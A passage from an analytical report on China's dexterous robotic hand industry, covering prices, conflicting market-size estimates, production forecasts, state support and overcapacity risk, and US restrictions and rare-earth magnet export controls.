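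ITES expects growing demand to push prices down further. A laboratory buying two hands may accept a high price, but a robot maker ordering 10,000 will bargain over every component or build the hand itself. In response, some hand makers are removing joints to cut costs, which could give factories a cheap, reliable hand but do little for dexterity.

Most humanoid makers are unprofitable, but their suppliers are beginning to make profits, especially those working on hands, according to *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* (Li, 2026). Parts suppliers are particularly well placed because they can sell motors and screws to several competing hand makers.

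Unitree shows that a robot maker can also cut prices and stay profitable. The pre-tax price of its G1 humanoid fell from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months. SemiAnalysis estimates that the G1 still has a gross margin of 67%, which would mean it costs about $9,000 to make. Gross margin leaves out research spending, though, and Unitree plans to spend almost $300 million on AI development.

### What the market figures count

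Humanoid.guide's summary of the Guardian report says that China's dexterous hand industry has passed 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), up from 13 billion in 2024. Yet GGII counted only about 19,200 hands sold in China in 2025. Dividing one figure by the other gives

50,000,000,000 ÷ 19,200 = 2.6 million yuan per hand

or several times the price of a Shadow hand. The two figures cannot describe the same market. A comparison with other estimates shows how much the definition matters.

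| Estimate | What it covers | Year | Units | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGII, in ITES | Dexterous hands sold in China | 2025 | 19,200 | — |
| Qianzhan, in Gasgoo | China's dexterous hand market | 2026 forecast | — | 960 million yuan |
| China Commercial Industry Research Institute, in Gasgoo | Robot hands worldwide | 2024 | 760,100 | $1.71 billion |
| QYResearch's *Global Dexterous Hands Market Research Report 2026* (2026) | Hands, grippers and prostheses worldwide | 2025 | 1.26 million | $2.37 billion |
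| China Electronics News (2026) | Whole humanoids from Chinese makers | 2025 | 14,400 | 1.55 billion yuan |
| Chinese media, in Humanoid.guide | China's dexterous hand industry | Not stated | — | Over 50 billion yuan |

Qianzhan, a Chinese research institute, says its 2026 forecast represents growth of 170%. This puts the 2025 market at about 356 million yuan, or 18,500 yuan for each of GGII's 19,200 hands, which is close to current prices. That total may be too low, because LinkerBot reported revenue of 260 million yuan in 2025, and Inspire's 10,000 hands would have brought in another 180 million at 18,000 yuan each. Exports may explain part of the gap. But even if the 2025 market were twice as large as Qianzhan's figure implies, it would be less than 2% of 50 billion yuan.

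The two global estimates are much larger because they include simpler devices. QYResearch counts vacuum, magnetic and pneumatic grippers as well as prosthetic hands. 黄细里 and 郭雨蒙 give the same 2024 market value as the China Commercial Industry Research Institute and describe two-finger grippers as dexterous hands. (Gasgoo prints the institute's $1.71 billion as yuan, but that would make the average device cost only about $300.)

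The 2024 figure converts to roughly 12 billion yuan, close to the 13 billion that the media gave for China that year. The media may therefore have started from a world total that includes grippers. That would not explain the jump to 50 billion, because 黄细里 and 郭雨蒙 forecast only 13% growth for 2025. Even QYResearch's broad world total for 2025 is only about a third of 50 billion yuan.

The 50 billion yuan is also about 32 times what China's humanoid makers earned from whole robots in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) puts worldwide humanoid sales at just over $500 million that year, which is also too little to include $7.4 billion of hands.

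Investment comes closer to the media's 50 billion yuan, as IT Juzi's totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about 42 billion. The media may have counted investment, or they may have added up the sales of every company in the supply chain. In any case, 50 billion yuan is not a year's sales of dexterous hands. Qianzhan does not expect China's market to pass 20 billion yuan until 2031.

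### Forecasts and production

GGII forecasts sales of 70,200 hands in China in 2026, more than three and a half times its 2025 count. The headline of the ITES article compares demand for about 70,000 hands with "fewer than 20,000 in production", but the lower figure is for 2025 sales. Production has grown much faster than the headline implies. LinkerBot would make 36,000 hands from May to December, just over half of GGII's forecast, if it made 4,500 a month, the middle of the range in Towson's *Linkerbot Dexterous Hands* (2026).

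LinkerBot aims to make 10,000 hands a month, or 120,000 a year, which would exceed the 70,200 forecast for 2026. Xynova, a newer firm, planned a factory to make another 10,000 a year. Makers can therefore probably produce enough hands to meet the forecast, but they may not sell all of them, and some of LinkerBot's go abroad. No full-year sales count for 2026 is available yet.

Most of the humanoids Unitree sold in the first nine months of 2025 had no dexterous hands, so assuming two per robot, as forecasts often do, can greatly overstate the number of hands shipped. ITES reports from Unitree's stock market filing that 445 of the 3,551 humanoids had dexterous hands from outside suppliers, 521 had Unitree's own and the other 73% had none. Gasgoo multiplied 15,000 humanoids by two and concluded that shipments of hands in 2025 passed 30,000. If all makers fitted hands at Unitree's rate, 15,000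 humanoids would need only about 8,200.

According to the filing, Unitree spent 17.88 million yuan on hands from outside suppliers in those nine months. If it bought two for each of the 445 robots and no spares, it paid about 20,100 yuan per hand, almost exactly the price ITES now gives for hands from Inspire, its main supplier.

The number of humanoids shipped is uncertain. TechNode (2026) reports worldwide shipments of about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, while a Chinese industry council cited by Gasgoo counts more than 40,000 from Chinese makers alone. TechNode's source projects 60,000 for the full year. Fitting each of those robots with a pair of hands would take 120,000 hands, but at Unitree's 2025 ratio of hands to humanoids the total would be only about 33,000. The rest of the demand for hands would have to come from laboratories and from factories that fit them to existing robot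 arms.

### State support and the risk of overcapacity

The Chinese government supported robotic hands well before the current boom. According to TF Securities (2025), the national robotics plan for 2016 to 2020 listed multi-fingered hands among the key parts to develop. USCC's *Humanoid Robots* (2024), a report by staff of a US congressional commission, describes the industry ministry's 2023 call for humanoids to become part of manufacturing supply chains by 2027. In 2024 Beijing announced a fund of about $1.4 billion for robotics in general, and Shanghai announced one of about the same size for humanoids.

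Support has grown since then. MERICS describes a national fund and three regional ones with a combined 1 trillion yuan to invest over 20 years, though the funds also cover other new technologies. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or subsidise purchases of humanoids.

Chinese humanoid makers received orders worth more than 2 billion yuan in 2025, many of them from state-owned companies, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Fortune. The state-owned companies bought robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. These orders help makers increase production and lower costs, but they are weak evidence that private factories find the robots worth their price.

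A representative of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned in November 2025 that an overcrowded humanoid market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. China had more than 140 humanoid makers with over 330 models that year. Nearly 100 companies now compete in dexterous hands, according to Gasgoo. The Wire China's *China says 100,000 humanoid robots will march off production lines this year* (2026) reports that makers are struggling to find buyers for the tens of thousands of robots they plan to build.

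A fleet of 100,000 humanoids could need from 54,000 to 200,000 dexterous hands, depending on how many of the robots get them. A maker that builds factories for 200,000 hands could have most of its machines idle.

### Import bans, tariffs and magnets

According to the Hangzhou government's *China's humanoid robots take the lead* (2026), the US Federal Communications Commission added some foreign-made advanced robots to its Covered List in July 2026, which blocks approval of new models that the commission considers a security risk. Counterpoint Research's *Meet The $3 Billion Chinese Startup Solving Elon Musk's Robotic Hands Problem* (2026) calls what is apparently the same measure an import ban on humanoid models.

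LinkerBot told Counterpoint that the ban does not cover hands and has not affected its American customers. The company could still lose sales if American companies stop buying the Chinese robots that use its hands. Ethan Qi, an analyst at Counterpoint, also warns of high tariffs. Component makers might avoid them by moving production to Southeast Asia, but doing so would take them away from the dense network of suppliers that keeps their costs low.

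Some American companies buy only part of the robot from China. Tau Robotics, a home-cleaning service in San Francisco, uses Unitree humanoids but designs its own cameras, claws and onboard computer. The company might avoid a tariff on hands, but not restrictions on the robots themselves.

China also has export controls that affect motors. In April 2025 its commerce ministry began to require export licences for several rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep their strength when hot, which is useful in a tightly packed hand. Musk said later that month that the magnet controls were affecting Optimus.

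Robotic hands need only a small amount of magnet material. A magnet 4 mm across and 12 mm long weighs about 1.1 grams, so a hand with 20 motors, each containing one of these magnets, needs roughly 23 grams, and all 70,200 hands in GGII's forecast would need about 1.6 tonnes. A foreign hand maker is therefore more likely to suffer from a late export licence than from a worldwide shortage. A motor can't run without its magnet, so one delayed shipment can stop a production line. Chinese makers can buy the same magnets at home without an export licence.
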